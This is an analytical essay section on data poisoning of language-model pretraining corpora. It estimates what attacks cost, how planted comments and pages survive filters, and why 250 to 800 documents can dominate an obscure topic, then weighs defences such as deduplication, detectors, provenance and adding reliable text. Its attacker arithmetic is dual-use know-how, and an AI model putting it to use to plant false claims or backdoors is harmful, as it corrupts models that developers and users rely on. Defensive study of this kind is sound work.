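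Nobody has measured what share of fluent false articles published on dedicated pages reach a finished training corpus. The nearest evidence comes from tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that Common Crawl holds 564 distinct documents from three addresses running such tools. One of these tools, Poison Fountain, serves text and computer code with deliberate errors. About two-thirds of its code samples contained invented facts or faults, but 93.6% passed a public set of filters for code, close to the 95.0% for ordinary code. The filters test a document's form but not whether its content is correct. Only 16.4% of the output from crawler traps such as Nepenthes passed filters for text.

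Those percentages cover filtering alone. The only figure from a finished corpus comes from FineWeb, which contained one of the 36 pages that Common Crawl had captured. That is a survival rate of 2.8%, but with so few pages the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 14%. For 250 documents to survive, Common Crawl would need to capture about 9,000 pages at a rate of 2.8%, or about 1,500 at 16.4%. Neither number includes pages that the crawler never found. Crawlers do sometimes collect dedicated sites in bulk. DFRLab counted about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, but how many of them survive filtering is unknown.

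### Three ways to price an attack

Alber and colleagues paid less than $100 for 50,000 false medical articles averaging 600 tokens, or less than 0.2 cents each. Futurism quotes their figure for the vaccine experiment, $5 for 2,000 articles, or 0.25 cents each. Both prices are for GPT-3.5.

The table applies the price of 0.2 cents to three goals. The first is the traditional goal, which is to control 0.1% of a corpus. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb, that is 15 billion tokens, or 25 million articles. The second is to place 250 documents, which were enough for a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The third is to reach an 80% share of a topic with 200 genuine documents, which takes 800 documents by the formula for topic share. The two middle columns use the survival rates for comments, about 4% per comment placed and 0.13% per page tried.

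| Goal | Documents that must survive | Comments to place | Pages to try | Cost of writing the survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of 15 trillion tokens | 25 million | 630 million | 19 billion | $50,000 |
| A fixed count of 250 | 250 | 6,300 | 192,000 | $0.50 |
| 80% of a topic with 200 genuine documents | 800 | 20,000 | 615,000 | $1.60 |

Writing a separate text for every comment placed, including those that filters later remove, would cost about 25 times as much: $1.3 million, $13 and $40.

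The top row is too optimistic for comments because it is based on article-length text. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged only about 50 tokens. At that length, filling 0.1% of the corpus would require 300 million surviving comments, and about 7.6 billion placed ones. At the 3.4% rate, about 73 million pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 archive would carry comments, so the attacker would have to put more than 100 on each page.

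With the same corpus and method, the attacker in the bottom row needs about 31,000 times fewer surviving documents than the attacker in the top row. A defender who considered only the top row might reasonably conclude that poisoning by comment is impossible. The bottom row's 800 documents would be enough only if 800 exposures exceeded the model's learning threshold, which nobody has measured for a false claim in a corpus of this size.

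### Placing, waiting and getting caught

Writing the text is the cheapest part of such an attack. Nobody has published a price for placing it, and the price would vary greatly between websites because one site owner might remove comments within minutes and another might never look at them. For dedicated pages, the attacker has to pay for hosting and keep the site online.

Waiting for a crawl costs little money, but the attacker cannot control when it happens. Soldaini and colleagues built the web part of Dolma from 25 of the 97 Common Crawl archives that existed in early 2024. The newest archive they used dated from early 2023, so this part of the corpus contains nothing posted after that. An attacker also can't tell whether an attempt has worked until a developer trains and releases a model. If it failed, the attacker may not be able to tell why.

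The risk of detection depends on the topic. Twenty thousand comments about an obscure person would probably far exceed everything else on the web about them, and anyone who searched for the name would notice. But few people search for such names, which is why the void exists. The same number of comments about a famous person would attract less notice but would also make up a much smaller share of the text about that person.

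Common Crawl's archives are public, so planted text can leave lasting evidence. An investigator who suspects a model's answer could search old archives to see when and where the claim appeared. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison two of the image datasets and found none.

### Where percentages still make sense

Corpus share is still a sensible measure for attacks on a model's general behaviour, such as the overall damage that Halder and colleagues measured. For these attacks, the number of documents needed rises with the size of the corpus. At 600 tokens per article, 0.1% of the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment is about 430,000 articles, while 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 25 million. If attacks always needed a 0.1% share, larger training runs would be safer.

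Percentages also work reasonably well for heavily covered topics, because the genuine text about them usually grows along with the corpus. If two million documents state the correct answer, an attacker who wants an 80% probability of the wrong one needs eight million surviving comments. At a survival rate of 4%, that means placing about 200 million. Doubling the corpus with more of the same kind of text would double both the surviving comments needed and the number to place, so the required share of the corpus would stay the same.

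Even a heavily covered topic can have little text on a specific point, such as how Boeing compares with Airbus. A percentage is reliable only when many documents address the claim the attacker wants to plant.

### Why ordinary filters may not lower topic share

Most filters remove a large share of genuine text as well as planted text. If an attacker has published *A* documents on a topic and other people have published *G*, and these survive at rates *s*ₐ and *s*ᵍ, then

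topic share = *A* × *s*ₐ / (*A* × *s*ₐ + *G* × *s*ᵍ)

When planted and genuine documents survive filtering at the same rate, that rate doesn't change the attacker's share of the topic. If 20,000 planted comments and 5,000 genuine pages both survive at 4%, 800 planted documents and 200 genuine ones remain, so the attacker has 80% of the documents on the topic. A stricter filter that halved both rates would leave 400 and 100, which is still 80%. The stricter filter would help only if 400 planted documents fell below the learning threshold.

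To reduce topic share, a defence has to remove planted text at a higher rate than genuine text, or add genuine text.

### Removing near-duplicates

Developers already remove duplicates, mainly to avoid wasting computing power on repeated text. Graf and colleagues included a filter that compares whole documents, but it didn't change how many planted comments survived. This is unsurprising, since two pages with the same comment usually differ in everything else.

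Comparing paragraphs might work better against repeated comments. Soldaini and colleagues used software that deletes very common paragraphs, and it removed about 70% of the paragraphs in their web data, mostly headers and navigation menus. No one appears to have tested this kind of filter on planted claims, and it would miss a reworded claim.

Removing duplicates can even increase an attacker's topic share. If 80 of the 200 genuine documents about a person are reprints of one news agency story, the filter reduces them to one and leaves 121 genuine documents. If the attacker's 800 documents all differ in wording, the filter removes none of them, and the attacker's topic share rises from 80% to 87%. This increase may overstate the attacker's gain, because the model may not have learned more from 80 reprints than from one copy.

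### Looking for suspicious text and concentrated sources

A developer could look for planted documents directly, but the best evidence on this, which comes from fine-tuning, is discouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, then tested three programs that detect unusual text and a language model that rated the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 37.8% and missed most of them.

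Poison made up about 2% of that data. In a corpus of ten billion documents, 800 planted ones would be far rarer, and a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would produce ten million false alarms. Running the detector on one topic at a time would solve that problem, but such detectors learn what normal text looks like from the data. In a data void, most of the data may come from the attacker, so the genuine documents could look unusual.

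Filters that compare many examples at once may do better. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that searches collections of captioned images for groups of examples that share patterns and could influence training together. In tests on 19 attack configurations, it suppressed a variety of attacks and kept much more clean data than some competing methods. But it also flagged clean data in collections with no poison, and an attacker who knew about the filter might adapt to it. It is unknown how well this approach would work on web text for language models.

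As a simpler check, a developer could calculate what fraction of the documents about a name come from the largest source, and look more closely when that fraction is high. Li and colleagues' work on state media shows that counting pages by publisher is practical in a finished corpus, but no published study appears to have used such counts to defend against poisoning.

This check would probably work best against an attacker with one large website, since thousands of comments on unrelated sites would look like many independent sources. It would also flag many honest topics, because a small town may have only one newspaper and a rare language only one broadcaster. Carlini and colleagues raise a related idea, trusting material only if it appears on many different websites, but leave the details to future work. Applied strictly, this rule would delete much of what is known about obscure subjects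 from the training data, including the true account that somebody is trying to protect.

### Tracking where text came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and how people have changed it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the provenance of pretraining data as often complex, layered and opaque, partly because developers combine so many collections. A web address alone doesn't show who wrote a comment on the page.

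Graf and colleagues propose several ways to use provenance but did not test any of them. Extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments with more caution.

Removing comments would block the attack they studied, but it could also remove much of the genuine text on niche subjects, where a hobbyist's reply may be the only written record of a fact. Developers also include some user-written text on purpose. Soldaini and colleagues list 4.4 billion documents in Dolma, of which 377 million are Reddit posts.

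Carlini and colleagues suggested that image datasets publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes, and six datasets now do so. Checking the hashes fully protects a downloader against altered images, but it also rejects many usable ones. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, mostly because of harmless changes such as resizing. A hash also can't show whether a document is accurate, so it would not help with a page that was false when the crawler first saved it.

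Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by delaying their release and applying any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate from past edits that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. They did not test this in a trial, and the average may overstate the protection for articles that few people watch. They found no comparable solution for Common Crawl, which has no trusted earlier version to compare with and no editors to correct it.

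### Adding reliable text

Adding reliable text is the only one of these defences that doesn't require anyone to identify the planted documents. It also gives developers an advantage over attackers, because they can put documents straight into the corpus without losing 96% of them before training. If an attacker has 800 documents on a topic and there are 200 genuine ones, 3,000 additional reliable documents would reduce the attacker's share of the topic from 80% to 20%. At the price Alber and colleagues paid, writing the additional documents would cost about $6.

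Checking the documents would cost far more, because someone has to know the true answer, and for an obscure subject the only evidence may be in a county archive or the memories of a few elderly residents. Without that knowledge, a language model writing the documents would draw on the same thin and possibly poisoned sources. The method also doesn't scale to every obscure subject. Adding 3,000 documents for each of the roughly five million entities in Wikidata5M would produce 15 billion documents, more than the ten-billion-document corpus in the earlier examples.

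Repeating the existing reliable documents is cheaper. Showing the model each of the 200 genuine documents 16 times would have the same effect on the ratio as adding 3,000 new ones, if repeated text teaches the model as much as new text. The developer would have to know which 200 to repeat. Repeating trusted sources such as Wikipedia is an obvious choice, but it would also amplify any false edit in the snapshot.

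No pretraining experiment has tested whether adding reliable text protects an obscure topic from planted claims, but the indirect evidence for this defence is better than for the others. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on particular facts by adding documents that mentioned them and retraining it. Krestnikov's smallest model favoured a consistent false rule less often as the share of false solutions fell. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened a backdoor with about 100 examples that addressed it directly, although they knew exactly what to correct.

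Zhang and colleagues propose that large developers gather direct evidence by planting harmless backdoors at several rates in real pretraining runs and checking which ones remain at the end. Developers could do the same with harmless claims about invented places, varying the number of planted and competing documents from place to place. They could then add reliable text about some of the places to see how much it takes to change the model's answer.
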